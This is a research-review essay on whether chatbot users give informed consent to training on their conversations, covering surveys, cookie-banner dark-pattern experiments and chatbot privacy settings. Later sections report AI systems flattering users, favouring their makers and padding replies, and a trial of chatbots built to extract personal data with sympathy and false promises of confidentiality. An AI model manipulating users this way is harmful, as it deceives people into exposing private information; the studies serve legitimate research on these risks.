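Interviews show where some of these beliefs come from. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) spoke to 19 ChatGPT users, most of whom didn't know they could opt out of training. Some misunderstood how the system produces an answer. Ive and colleagues cite the study as evidence that some users believe ChatGPT searches the internet and summarises what it finds. Many chatbots can now search the web, but a user who thinks they only search and summarise has no reason to expect that a model could memorise her words and repeat them to someone else.

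The word "learn" can also mislead users. If Ruth tells a chatbot that her brother is called Tom, it will use the name for the rest of the conversation, although the model hasn't changed. She could reasonably think that this is all the company means by "learning from your conversations", and that it ends when she closes the chat. None of these surveys measured how many people believe this.

Some users also believe that medical confidentiality protects what they type. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds doctors, hospitals, insurers and the firms that work for them. It doesn't normally cover a chatbot that someone uses on their own. Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans about using general-purpose chatbots for mental health, and some thought the law protected these conversations as it would a session with a therapist. Gumusel and colleagues summarise the confusion as mistaking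 a chatbot's human-like empathy for accountability.

A study with 19 or 21 interviews can show that a belief exists but not how common it is. Turow's much larger survey suggests that this belief is widespread. About eight in ten Americans didn't know that HIPAA doesn't stop apps from selling their users' health data to marketers.

A mistake like this could easily change what someone is willing to type. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information. In a Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. The surveys had different samples, so they don't show how many people hold both views. Anyone who holds both and knows that chatbots normally store conversations has a reason not to mention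 her symptoms.

### Whether it is rational not to read

A defender of notice and consent could accept all these figures and reply that people choose not to know. Reading a policy takes time and rarely changes anything, so a sensible person skips it and accepts the risk. McDonald and Cranor similarly argued that for most users the time spent on a policy outweighs the benefit, according to Dark Reading's *Research paper seeks to quantify loss of time spent reading*. Tkacik (2017) reported in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies* that even Cranor, who studies privacy policies for a living, doesn't spend 244 hours a year reading them.

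This is a good reason not to blame users, but it doesn't make them informed. A patient may have an excellent reason for not reading a nine-page form, such as being in pain. If the risk to her bile duct appeared only in that form, she still didn't know about it when she signed.

People can choose to go without information, as some patients do when they tell their surgeon they would rather not hear the details, and doctors can respect that choice. Such a patient knows she isn't being told everything, and she is relying on a person whose job is to act in her interest. But someone who taps "Accept" to get to a chatbot may not know there is anything to decide, and the company that wrote the terms gains from the user's agreement.

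The argument that privacy policies take too long to read is also weaker for chatbots than for the web in general. Ruth can find out what one company does with what she tells it about her headaches without reading 1,462 policies. King and colleagues found the relevant facts about OpenAI spread over six documents. If each were as long as the average policy in 2008, she could read them all in an hour. That might be worth it for someone who confides in a chatbot every day, though she would have to know which six documents to look for.

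Even if it is rational for users to skip a 15,000-word policy, it may be rational for them to read a notice of fewer than 30 words. A company could write, "We will train on this chat unless you switch training off. Staff may read it. Deleting it later won't change models we have already trained." Reading that takes less than ten seconds. If users are right to ignore long policies, a company that puts an important fact only in a long policy can expect most of them never to learn it, and it can't treat their silence as informed agreement.

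### Whether the gist is enough

A better defence is that most chatbot users have some idea that companies use chats to improve their products. On this view, the three-quarters of Malki and colleagues' participants who had heard of training knew enough, and the surveys that find widespread ignorance test knowledge of unimportant details.

The defence is right that users can decide sensibly whether to let a company train on their chats without understanding how training works. But a rough idea of how their chats are used can leave out the fact they would care about most.

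Malki and colleagues' survey allows a test of this, because the same people rated their concern about several descriptions from 1 to 5. Only 9% chose 4 or 5 for the description that a company uses chats to train and improve its models. The share was 30% for the description that information used in training stays in the model even after the original is deleted, and 42% for the description that someone with technical skill could force a chatbot to reveal other users' personal data and chats.

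The second description adds one fact to the first, and more than three times as many people were seriously concerned about it. It isn't surprising that the third sounds worse, because it describes an attack, though one that might never happen to any particular user. Malki and colleagues suspect that people took "training" to mean ordinary product improvement and didn't associate it with memorisation. If so, many people who knew roughly how their chats were used were comfortable with a milder practice than the real one. One participant complained that "you're not sure what you're even being asked permission for".

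Some of the 30% might still agree to training despite their concern, because they think the risk is small or the product is worth it. The survey shows that the gist leaves out facts that worry people, but not how often those facts would change their decisions.

### How much a user needs to know

The comparison with surgery suggests that a chatbot user, like a patient, needs to know the facts that could reasonably change her mind. She should know that the company will train on her chats unless she refuses, how to refuse, and what she would lose by refusing. She should also know that people may read what she writes, that she can't withdraw it from a model already trained, and that the company doesn't owe her a doctor's confidentiality. This would all fit on a phone screen. The list leaves out how likely she is to be harmed, because nobody has good figures on that.

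Few users meet even this standard, since it requires knowing all of these facts at once. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, only 14.1% knew they could opt out, so at most 14.1% knew both this and that their provider trained on chats. The upper limit in Malki and colleagues' sample is 28.9%, before excluding people who misunderstood what the opt-out does or hadn't heard that staff may read chats.

Of the 211 people in that sample, 61 knew about the opt-out and only 15 said they had used it. So about a fifth of the sample knew they could opt out but had not. They come closest to informed agreement, though some of them may have meant to opt out and not done it.

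A better survey would question users of a single service, because the right answers depend on a person's country, plan and settings. With permission, researchers would check each person's answers against their account. They would start with an open question, such as what happens to a chat after the user closes it, and mention training only afterwards, so that the questions didn't reveal the answers. They would then count how many people knew every fact on the list.

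Researchers could test whether knowing the gist is enough by correcting people's mistakes. Participants would answer questions about how their chats are used, and a randomly chosen half would learn which of their answers were wrong and what the right ones were. Everyone would then see the setting that allows their chats to be used for training and decide whether to change it. If the two groups made similar choices, the missing facts didn't matter much to their decisions, and the gist was enough. If many more of the corrected group turned training off, some people had been leaving it on because of a mistake.

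Even if users understood the policy well on average, that would not show that any particular person had consented. If 80% of users understood what training involved, the other 20% would not have given informed consent to it. The company can't tell which group Ruth is in unless it checks what she understands before it uses her message.

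## How defaults, interface design and repeated requests shape the choice

Suppose Ruth does understand what will happen to her message, and the training setting on her account is on. The company's records look the same whether she wants her message about her headaches to help train the next model, meant to switch the setting off and forgot, or gave up on switching it off when she saw what else would stop working.

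Meaningful consent must be informed, voluntary and actively given, and the way a company asks can undermine the last two conditions. A default is the setting that applies to everyone who does nothing. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people towards a choice they would not make if the company presented the options evenly, for instance by hiding the button for refusing. Consent fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to consent requests as they receive more of them. Most of the evidence comes from cookie banners, which websites use to ask visitors to allow tracking, because researchers can change a banner and count how many people click each option.

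### What a ticked box does

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments that varied the cookie notice on a German shopping website and recorded what 82,890 visitors did over about four months from November 2018. In one experiment, each visitor saw one of nine notices. Two of them listed the same categories of cookies, such as analytics and marketing, with a box beside each. The boxes started empty in one version and ticked in the other. Utz and colleagues then compared their results with data on about 2,000 websites that used similar notices from a company called Cookiebot.

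| People who submitted a choice and accepted everything | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
|---|---|---|
| German shopping website | 0.16% of 1,239 | 83.55% of 1,380 |
| Cookiebot's customers | 5.59% of 1.1 million | 98.84% of 2.0 million |

The 0.16% on the German website was two people. The gap is just as wide in Cookiebot's figures, though they don't come from an experiment, since each website's owner picked the design.

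Most visitors to the German site left within seconds without answering the notice. When its boxes were ticked by default, about 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users who saw it accepted everything, compared with fewer than 0.1% of users when the boxes were empty.

When the notice simply offered "Accept" and "Decline", more visitors accepted cookies than declined them. Depending on the notice, the same website's visitors could look almost unanimously opposed to tracking or overwhelmingly in favour of it. Many were probably clicking whatever would make the notice go away. Of the 61 survey respondents who had clicked a notice, 44 said they did so because it annoyed them.

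Utz and colleagues also asked visitors what "Decline" would do, and 28 of the 94 who answered expected it to keep them out of the website. Very few visitors took the survey, so the true share could be quite different. But someone who clicks "Accept" because she wrongly thinks "Decline" would keep her out is not choosing between her real options.

A training setting that is on by default is a pre-ticked box that the user may never see. Ruth agrees to it just by continuing to type, while the visitors in the experiment at least had to press a button under the list of categories.

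### Hiding the way to refuse

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens et al., 2020) examined the consent notices on 680 popular British websites in September 2019. Half the sites had no "reject all" button, and only 12.6% had one that was as easy to reach as the "accept all" button. Only 11.8% met three basic requirements of European law: people must consent by a clear action, refusing must be as easy as accepting, and no optional box may start ticked.

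In one experiment, 40 people in the United States used a browser extension that inserted consent pop-ups into their ordinary browsing. Moving "reject all" from the first page of the pop-up to a later one raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93% of cases, people never went past the first page.

Afterwards, the researchers showed participants a record of their answers and asked whether it matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed at least somewhat. Some said the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the second page. Most participants were young and had degrees, and the researchers recruited many through a computer science mailing list, so less technical users might have had even more trouble.

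A larger experiment found a smaller effect of the same kind. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, recruited 563 American users of the Chrome browser and randomly varied the banner they saw on each new website. Wherever possible, the software sent their answers to the website, so the choices had real consequences. The table's figures for banners with a hidden button are the responses on a neutral banner plus the estimated effect of hiding that button, based on a week of everyday browsing.

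| What people did | All options visible | "Reject all" hidden | "Accept all" hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted all cookies | 61% | 66% | 18% |
| Rejected all cookies | 14% | 5% | 23% |
| Accepted some | 3% | 5% | 7% |
| Closed the banner | 22% | 24% | 52% |

Hiding the option to refuse behind one more click cut refusals by about two-thirds. When the researchers hid "accept all" instead, most people who would have accepted closed the banner rather than look for the button. An extra click therefore makes people less likely to give whichever answer requires it, which suggests that many had only a weak preference.

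The effect on acceptance was probably smaller than in the earlier study because hiding the reject button can only change the behaviour of people who would otherwise have refused. Participants in the study by Nouwens and colleagues rejected everything in 34% of their answers, even though some designs hid the button.

Purely visual tricks had much less effect. Putting "accept all" at the top raised acceptance by at most four points, and greying out the other buttons produced no measurable further increase.

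It is harder to interpret the choice of people who closed the banner. When Farronato and colleagues asked participants what closing it meant, 52% thought it rejected cookies. Most American websites treat it as acceptance, so someone who closes the banner may be tracked while believing she has refused. The tests of chatbot websites showed that even an actual refusal may not stop every tracker.

When refusing takes more steps than accepting, a company can collect more acceptances without changing what users want, so it can't cite the extra acceptances as evidence of their preferences. A hospital would have the same problem if it put "yes" on the front of a form and kept the "no" forms on another floor. The extra steps don't change everyone's choice, though. On the German website, visitors who wanted to decline cookies did so at similar rates even when it took five or six more clicks. And someone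 who would have accepted on a neutral banner has not consented any less because the refusal option was on another page.

Many people care little about cookies, so they might resist more when asked to sign up for a service. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested this by offering a fictitious service to large samples that matched the American adult population online. Strahilevitz (2022) explained in slides for California's privacy agency that they ran an experiment because companies' wide use of dark patterns implies, but does not prove, that they work. According to the University of Chicago Law School, people who faced mild dark patterns were more than twice as likely to sign up as the control group, and those who faced aggressive ones were nearly four times as likely.

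People who saw the mild patterns were less likely to get angry, so a company that steers its users gently may never hear a complaint. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *The Siren Song of LLMs* that the experiment also found less educated people more susceptible to the mild patterns. Mild steering will therefore tend to produce more agreement from the people least able to spot it.

### Whether people tire of being asked

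Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers of consent notices, once reported that over 90% of users had agreed to data processing. This figure doesn't show that people agreed out of fatigue, because willing users, pre-ticked boxes or hidden refusal options would produce the same result. Fatigue is a change in how people respond as requests pile up, and a single acceptance rate can't measure that change.

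People's own accounts are slightly better evidence. In the study by Nouwens and colleagues, participants complained about how often the pop-ups appeared and said they were tired of them. Thirteen of the 61 people who clicked a notice on the German website said they did it out of habit. These answers show irritation and routine, but they don't show that anyone gave later requests less thought than earlier ones.

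Participants in the pop-up study chose particular purposes or companies to allow in only 17 of 1,280 answers. Nouwens and colleagues say they can't tell whether people were unable to make such choices, uninterested in them or tired of being asked.

To measure fatigue directly, researchers have to change only the number of requests. Farronato and colleagues did this by randomly assigning participants to see a banner at most every ten minutes or at most every hour. An earlier draft, *Data Sharing and Website Competition* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2024), reports that the first group saw 76% more banners. The two groups made much the same choices.

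This is the best test of the three, but it doesn't rule out fatigue. Given the margin of error, acceptance in the frequent group could have been anywhere from about six points lower to eight points higher. The researchers also point out that the difference between the groups may have been too small, since one saw banners on 53% of the websites it visited and the other on 30%. And if people stop reading banners after the first few dozen they ever see, an experiment on experienced internet users would miss the change because it happened before the experiment began.

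Over the week, the share of banners participants closed without answering rose by an average of nearly two percentage points a day. The researchers also compared each person's later choices with their earlier ones. For every ten additional websites a person visited, they were about two points more likely to close a banner and two points less likely to accept. The researchers think participants were most likely losing interest in the study. If the cause was fatigue instead, it led people to stop answering rather than to accept, so the default applied.

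The evidence that repeated requests wear people into agreeing is weak, but there is stronger evidence that they waste people's time. Participants spent an average of seven seconds on a neutral cookie banner. Using a model of how people value their time, Farronato and colleagues estimate that choosing once in the browser would be worth $3.70 a week more to the average user than even the best-designed banners. The EU's proposed reform of its cookie rules includes a similar idea.

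A chatbot company has less excuse for wearing users down with repeated requests, because it needs to ask only once whether it can train on their conversations. But users may already be in the habit of dismissing any prompt that interrupts what they came to do.

### The controls on chatbots

Zhang and colleagues' interviews with 19 ChatGPT users show how an early version of these controls worked. In August 2023, OpenAI offered two ways to opt out of training.

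OpenAI offered two ways to opt out of training. The first was a switch in the settings, which all but one participant found. It controlled training and chat history together, so anyone who turned off training also lost the record of their conversations. Several participants were reluctant to use it for that reason. One said, "It's like something mandatory." The second let people keep their history, but they had to fill in a form that OpenAI linked from a help article. None of the participants found the form on their own.

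Several participants had expected to opt out one conversation at a time, as with a browser's private mode, and would have preferred that. One man who paid for ChatGPT Plus was surprised that OpenAI trained on his chats.

OpenAI has since separated the two settings, but Christakis describes a similar trade-off at Google in 2026. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google generally stops saving her chats, and she can't easily go back to a half-finished letter or a long conversation about an illness. The same setting also controls whether Google may use her chats to improve its services. Google could reasonably say that a user who doesn't want it to keep her chats can't expect to find them later, but she might well want Google to store a conversation for her without using it for anything else, as she would expect of an email.

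In September 2025, Anthropic reversed a default for Claude users. If a user left the setting alone, Anthropic used to keep her chats out of training, and now it includes them. The experiment with ticked boxes suggests that a reversal like this could bring in a great many conversations without changing anyone's opinion of training.

Anthropic also ties training to storage, keeping chats for five years instead of 30 days if the user hasn't opted out. Some connection is practical, because a company can't train a future model on a chat it has already deleted. But no setting lets a user contribute to one model without having her chats about, say, her marriage kept for five years. Christakis recommends that companies let people decide about history, training and storage separately.

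The two arrangements push users in opposite directions. At Google, and at OpenAI in 2023, users who refuse lose something they want, which discourages refusal. At Anthropic, users who agree have their data kept for five years, which ought to make them more careful about agreeing. But this can't influence people who never looked at the setting, and under an opt-out they are treated as having agreed, so their data is kept for five years too.

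At some providers, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides a user's opt-out from model training. Unlike silence, the click is an action, but the user means it as a rating and gets no warning that it permits anything else. The company has a fair reason to want the conversation, because it can't learn much from a rating without seeing what the user rated. It could ask her, "May we use this chat to improve our models?" when she clicks.

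Few users seem to have opted out. About 7% of the people in Malki and colleagues' British survey said they had, compared with four of the ten students whose privacy panel linked directly to the setting. The two groups and their circumstances differed, and ten students are too few to establish a rate. Still, the contrast fits the cookie pop-up findings, where people rarely used options they couldn't see on the first page.

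### When the chatbot does the steering

A chatbot can also influence a choice through what it writes. If Ruth asks it whether to leave the training setting on, its reply could be entirely accurate and still favour the company's interest, for example by describing the benefits warmly and mentioning the risks in a subordinate clause.

Shi and colleagues call this sort of influence an LLM dark pattern, whether the company intended it or it emerged from training. They sorted these patterns into 11 kinds, drawing on earlier research and 482 reported incidents involving chatbots. Some, such as favouring a particular brand, are close to ordinary advertising. Others depend on conversation, such as flattery, uninvited personal questions, and needless follow-up questions that keep the user talking. The paper also cites reports that a conversational search service was testing advertisements in the form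 of suggested follow-up questions.

The researchers then showed 34 people a scenario for each kind, with a manipulative and a neutral reply to the same message, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Thirty-one participants noticed when the chatbot recommended particular products to someone who had asked which colour of light would help them sleep. Only 17 noticed the flattery, and 19 noticed the padding. In another scenario, the chatbot congratulated a user on stopping their medication, and one participant found the reply "heart-warming".

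People would probably notice less manipulation in everyday use. The participants had a neutral reply beside the manipulative one, and the interviewer had just asked them about manipulation. They were also all under 30, and many were studying computing or design. But the researchers wrote the replies, so the study can't show how often real chatbots produce manipulative ones.

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tried to measure how often models use dark patterns. They sent 660 prompts to 14 models, all now old, and had three other models judge the replies. On average, the judges found a dark pattern in 48% of conversations, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke this behaviour, so ordinary users would have met it less often. The judges may also not have been impartial, since Gemini was more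 lenient than the other two when judging whether Gemini models favoured Google.

The category most directly relevant to consent is brand bias, where a model makes its developer or products look better than they are. The judges found it in 29% of the conversations meant to provoke it. A model that ranks its maker's chatbot first might also describe its maker's privacy settings too favorably, but neither study tested whether chatbots steer people's decisions about their data.

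Christakis asked five chatbots how likely it was that unpublished academic ideas from a chat would leak to other users. All five began by calling the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek advised the user to assume that other people could read anything they typed. These warnings are franker than most privacy policies, but a user in a hurry might read only the first sentence. Replies to this one question also can't show how a chatbot would answer someone about to switch training off.

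Researchers could test whether chatbots steer users in their maker's favour by asking each one for advice about its own company's training setting, then about an identical setting at a rival. A chatbot that recommended opting out more often at the rival would be favouring its maker. Researchers would need to repeat the question in many forms, including from a user who had just confided something painful.

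### Whether any default is neutral

A chatbot company can object that it has to do something with Ruth's message before she has expressed a view. It must choose a default setting, and "off" is as much its decision as "on".

The two defaults don't carry the same risk. If the company wrongly assumes that Ruth objects, it can ask her tomorrow and train on the message then. If it wrongly assumes that she agrees, it may have trained a model on the message before she finds out, and she can't take it back. Starting with "off" gives the company fewer conversations, from a less representative set of users, but it can make up some of that loss by asking users for permission.

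The strongest evidence for setting the default to "on" comes from Farronato and colleagues, who estimated how much cookie users would benefit under different rules. Among banners on individual websites, the best showed every option clearly and treated closing the banner as acceptance. This makes sense if most people would have accepted anyway. But the advantage was tiny, with an average benefit per choice of 2.52 units, compared with 2.47 when closing the banner meant refusal. The majority's small gain also came with a large loss for people who generally prefer to reject cookies, whose average benefit fell from 0.97 to −0.14. The estimates also leave out effects on anyone else, such as Ruth's brother.

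Users who say nothing about a default have not consented to it, even if the default made everyone better off. A company that trains on users' conversations by default has to justify the practice by its benefits or its low risk, not by claiming that users agreed.

A chatbot provider could avoid having a default by making people answer before their first chat. Nouwens and colleagues found that people ignored consent requests 3.6 times as often when a banner let them keep browsing as when a pop-up blocked the page. Those who answered accepted at the same rate on both, so blocking the page gets more answers without biasing them. But some of the answers won't mean much. One person who accepted every time "just did it to make the window go away".

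A neutral screen would show "yes" and "no" buttons of the same size, in random order, with neither preselected. Users who refused would keep every feature and would not see the request again the following week. Any user could later change their answer in as many clicks as it took to give it.

A company could measure the effect of its default by randomly dividing new users into three groups: one with training on, one with training off, and one that had to choose. Suppose that after a month, 90% of the first group, 10% of the second and 58% of the third were letting the company train on their chats. If a default never pushes anyone towards the opposite choice, 10% of users would share their chats under either default, 10% would refuse under either, and 80% would keep whichever setting they were given. Since 58% of users would say yes if they had to choose, turning training on by default would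 let the company use the chats of another 32% who would have said no.

The researchers would also have to check that the screen is neutral. If changing a button's colour or a word in the question moved the 58% very far, the screen wouldn't be neutral yet, and they couldn't trust the 32 figure either.

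## What people disclose in conversation, and why

Someone who accepts a chatbot company's terms doesn't yet know what she will tell the chatbot, even if she knows what the company will do with it. Suppose Ruth opened her account two years ago to get help with a cover letter, and left the training setting on because she didn't care who saw the letter. That setting would still have applied when she typed her message about the headaches.

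### Agreeing first and disclosing later

A defender of notice and consent can reply that Ruth decides what to disclose every time she presses "send", and that nobody forces her to mention her brother. People accept this reasoning for recorded phone calls, where a caller who hears at the start that the bank is recording her can decide what to say.

That works for the caller because she heard the warning a minute ago. Chatbot users seem to have the terms of use in mind much less often. Most of the students who tried the privacy panel had shown no sign of thinking about privacy without it. The one who did began by leaving out the sender and recipient lines of the emails she pasted in, but Hadi Nezhad and colleagues report that she had stopped withholding anything by the later tasks.

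Consent can still be valid when people agree to terms long before they disclose something. People starting therapy agree to terms at the first session, and months later say things they didn't expect to say. This is acceptable because the therapist's duty of confidentiality covers whatever comes up. A training setting gives no such protection, so the more Ruth confides, the more she exposes under a permission she gave for a cover letter. *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use language models, argues that people who confide in these tools create records far more sensitive than their search histories.

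People can also disclose things piece by piece in conversation. If Ruth had typed only "I keep getting headaches", the chatbot might have asked when they were worst, then whether anyone in her family had been ill, then whether she had talked to anyone about it. By answering each question sensibly, she could have revealed everything in her original message without ever deciding to.

Li and colleagues argue that consent should be an ongoing process that pays special attention to when people disclose things. A company could follow this advice by asking to train on a conversation after it ends, when the user knows what she has said. Asking after every chat would bring back the problem of repeated requests, but a company could leave training off by default and ask only about the few conversations it most wanted.

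### What donated conversations contain

Two research teams have measured disclosure by paying people to download and donate their ChatGPT histories. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a language model to sort 179,057 conversations and found personal health information in about 21% of them. The conversations came from the same 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan whose country and gender Zaman and Garimella tried to infer.

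Most of this was fairly mild. In 14% of all conversations, the user had only described habits such as diet, exercise and sleep, or given an age, gender or occupation as background to a health question. About 7% contained something more serious, such as current symptoms, the name of a hospital or doctor, or a condition that carries stigma. The median donor had 75 conversations, so at that rate about five would be in the more serious group. In 632 conversations, the model found direct identifiers, such as a patient number or a full name linked to a condition.

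The researchers told the model to assume that a symptom, drug or test result was the user's own unless the user said otherwise. Some of the 21% may therefore concern a child or a parent, who had even less say in whether the information was shared. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the model's decisions and judged 94% of them correct, but they were reviewing its labels and reasons, which makes agreement easier than if they had made the decisions independently.

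Women disclosed health information in 27% of their conversations and men in 18%. The rate was 33% in Brazil, compared with 18% or 19% in the other three countries. Zaman and Hoque suggest that long waits for public healthcare lead Brazilians to ask a chatbot instead, but they didn't test this.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, looked for personal data of any kind in the chat histories of 300 people, half from the United States and the rest from Germany, Italy, Spain and France. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each message using the GDPR's broad definition, which covers names and contact details as well as health and religion. The model detected personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of messages. Zaman and Garimella's 34.5% is also a share of messages, so it is comparable to the 22%.

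More than half of the conversations about mental health, job applications and drafting emails contained personal data, as did 51% of those about health. Someone who asks ChatGPT to write to her landlord gives her name and address because the letter needs them, not because she is confiding in it. When people treated ChatGPT as a companion, over 35% of their messages contained personal data, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or an assistant. The subject may matter less to users than to the law, since Tran and colleagues' respondents gave sharing similar ratings whatever the conversations were about.

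Karnam and colleagues also found that personal disclosure became more common over time. In the early part of the data, which begins in 2023, between 60% and 70% of participants disclosed something personal. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share rose to over 90%, and people disclosed a wider variety of facts. The researchers think this may reflect growing trust.

It could also reflect growing use. Suppose each conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data, independently of the others. Someone who has three conversations in a month then has a 73% chance of disclosing something, because 1 − 0.65³ ≈ 0.73. With six conversations, the chance rises to 92%, even though she is no more open than before. People also changed what they talked about. Conversations with GPT-4o were a third more likely to be about health than those with the older GPT-3.5, and about half as likely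 to be about programming. Researchers would have to compare what the same person disclosed on the same subject in different years to find out whether people had become more trusting.

Neither group of donors represents chatbot users in general. Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and paid them $5 for their conversations. People who had a lot they wanted to keep private may have declined to donate, or deleted some chats first.

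The overall rates are also rough. When Karnam and colleagues checked a sample of 262 exchanges, GPT-4o's labels for personal data were 79% accurate. If 22% of messages contain personal data, a program that always answered "no" would be 78% accurate, although the test may also have required GPT-4o to identify the type of data. The large differences between subjects are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

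A chatbot can keep what users tell it after the conversation ends, even if they never asked it to. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 facts that ChatGPT had saved to its memory, and found that the user had asked it to remember something just beforehand in fewer than 5% of cases. They searched for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, so they may have missed a few requests. ChatGPT could turn a complaint about a cough into a note that the user has a persistent cough. OpenAI has since changed how memory works, so these figures describe the older version.

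### Why people tell chatbots so much

The most ordinary reason for disclosing details is that a chatbot gives better answers when it has more information. One student in the privacy panel study kept people's names in some emails because she wanted them in the summary. Another kept part of each address in case the chatbot needed it to estimate travel times. A third removed some details and was pleased that the answer was no worse. People who disclose for this reason are making a choice, but they have to guess which details matter. For example, a chatbot answering a question about headaches can use Ruth's age but doesn't need Martin's name.

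People also find some things easier to tell a machine. Li and colleagues cite studies from before ChatGPT in which people were more open with a virtual agent than with a human interviewer, apparently because they expected less judgment. Some users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (Cao, Laabadli and colleagues, 2026) felt the same way. One said he could tell ChatGPT more than he might tell a person, because there was no reason to be embarrassed in front of a computer program.

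The researchers interviewed 21 Americans who had felt empathy from a chatbot. Almost all reported sharing more when they felt it, and some had talked about grief or trauma. Most took no steps to protect their privacy.

Almost all of these users described the chatbot's empathy as a simulation, so a reminder that "you are talking to an AI" would have given them no new information. They opened up because they felt understood, for instance when the chatbot remembered an earlier conversation or picked up on a feeling they hadn't named. One woman who had lost her father valued how a chatbot connected her grief to things she had already told it.

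A few made a mistake that matters more for consent, which was to treat a chatbot's empathetic manner as evidence that the company behind it would protect their data well. One said he would probably share more with a chatbot meant for emotional support than with ChatGPT, because he would expect the support chatbot's makers to put security first.

Sympathy could also backfire. Two people felt manipulated when a chatbot failed at a task and then responded to their frustration instead of the problem. One said this made her less open.

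Cao and colleagues interviewed people who had already felt empathy from a chatbot and relied on their memories, so the interviews can't show how much the empathy increased disclosure. Experiments are better suited to measuring this. Cao and colleagues cite work by a team led by Yi-Chieh Lee, which found that people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. This is reciprocity, the habit of answering one confidence with another. When a chatbot uses it, the user reveals real information in response to invented feelings.

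Follow-up questions probably draw out more detail too, but the donated conversations don't show how much. The share of conversations in which the user took up a question or suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost half afterwards. Users disclosed personal data in about 60% of these conversations, and in about 40% of those where they ignored every suggestion. However, Karnam and colleagues counted giving ChatGPT information it had asked for as taking up its question or suggestion, so some of the difference comes from the definition.

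The researchers also found personal data in 26% of exchanges where ChatGPT sounded human, compared with 20% where it didn't. Each exchange was a user's message and the reply to it, so if a user mentions a death and ChatGPT answers "I'm so sorry", the human-sounding reply can't have caused the disclosure.

### A trial of chatbots built to collect personal data

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested some of these techniques in a randomised trial. They created 12 chatbots by combining three language models with four sets of instructions, and assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot. Participants could talk about anything and knew only that the study was about their experience of using a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

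One version of each chatbot had ordinary instructions. The researchers designed the other three to extract personal data.

| Version | What it did | Personal data it collected | How participants saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted normally | Almost none | Low risk |
| Direct | Asked openly for personal data throughout | The most, level with "benefit first" | Risky, and asked for too much |
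| Benefit first | Answered the user, then asked for personal data | The most, level with "direct" | Risky, and asked for too much |
| Reciprocal | Also offered sympathy, told stories about other people and promised confidentiality | Less than those two, but more than the ordinary version | Less risky than those two, and as trustworthy as the ordinary version |

The pushier chatbots made people defensive. One participant complained, "I felt like I was being interrogated." The researchers checked participants' answers against recruitment records and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or benefit-first version and only four to the reciprocal one.

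The reciprocal version collected fewer facts, but more of them were probably true. It is the most worrying of the three for consent, because its users noticed less risk while giving away real information. Its promise of confidentiality was also part of a strategy for collecting their data, and someone who speaks freely because of such a promise isn't giving informed consent.

The largest model collected more personal data than the two smaller ones. Participants were more likely to feel that it asked for too much, but they didn't see it as a greater privacy risk.

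The researchers then compared chatbots with a form. They recruited another 50 people and offered them a more personalised chat if they filled in details such as their age, city and income. The form was optional, and only 12 people (24%) disclosed anything. With the largest model, 40 of the 43 people using the reciprocal version had disclosed something personal (93%), as had 39 of the 40 using the benefit-first version (97.5%).

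Answers in the reciprocal chat were also more detailed than those on the form. One person wrote "I like country music" on the form, while a chat participant who wanted honeymoon advice described meeting her fiancé at 16 and said her mother still opposed the match.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of conversation itself. Zhan and colleagues recruited the form group separately rather than randomly assigning people to a form or a chat. They also picked the two chatbot versions that had collected the most data. The form asked once and had a button for continuing without answering, while the chatbots could ask repeatedly. Someone who mentioned a single hobby during a long chat could count as having disclosed something. The three people who filled in every field of the form all gave false information.

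The ordinary version is a fairer comparison for the chat format, and it collected almost nothing. But its users were paid participants with no particular reason to confide in it, whereas Ruth had had headaches for six weeks. The result doesn't mean that ordinary chatbots collect little from people who need help.

Zhan and colleagues worry more about outsiders using chatbots to extract personal data than about AI companies doing so, because OpenAI and other companies let almost anyone publish a customised chatbot on their platforms. A user who has read OpenAI's privacy policy still doesn't know what instructions a stranger has given a chatbot. The trial provides no evidence that OpenAI or its competitors instruct their main chatbots to extract personal data.

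Participants had agreed that the researchers could publish their chats after anonymising them. When the researchers tried to do this, they found that even without names, details such as the dates of someone's career moves could identify a person, so they kept the conversations private.

### Whether people overshare

Researchers often call this behaviour oversharing. Li and colleagues use the word for disclosing more sensitive or identifying information than a question requires, or more than people would naturally share without a chatbot. These two standards can differ greatly, as Ruth's message shows.

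By the second standard, Ruth overshared, because she told a chatbot something she was keeping from her husband. But her silence at home may be the problem. If the chatbot's answer leads her to see a doctor about six weeks of morning headaches, telling it was a good decision. A person too ashamed to describe a symptom to anyone is sharing too little, so what people tell each other is a poor measure of how much they should disclose.

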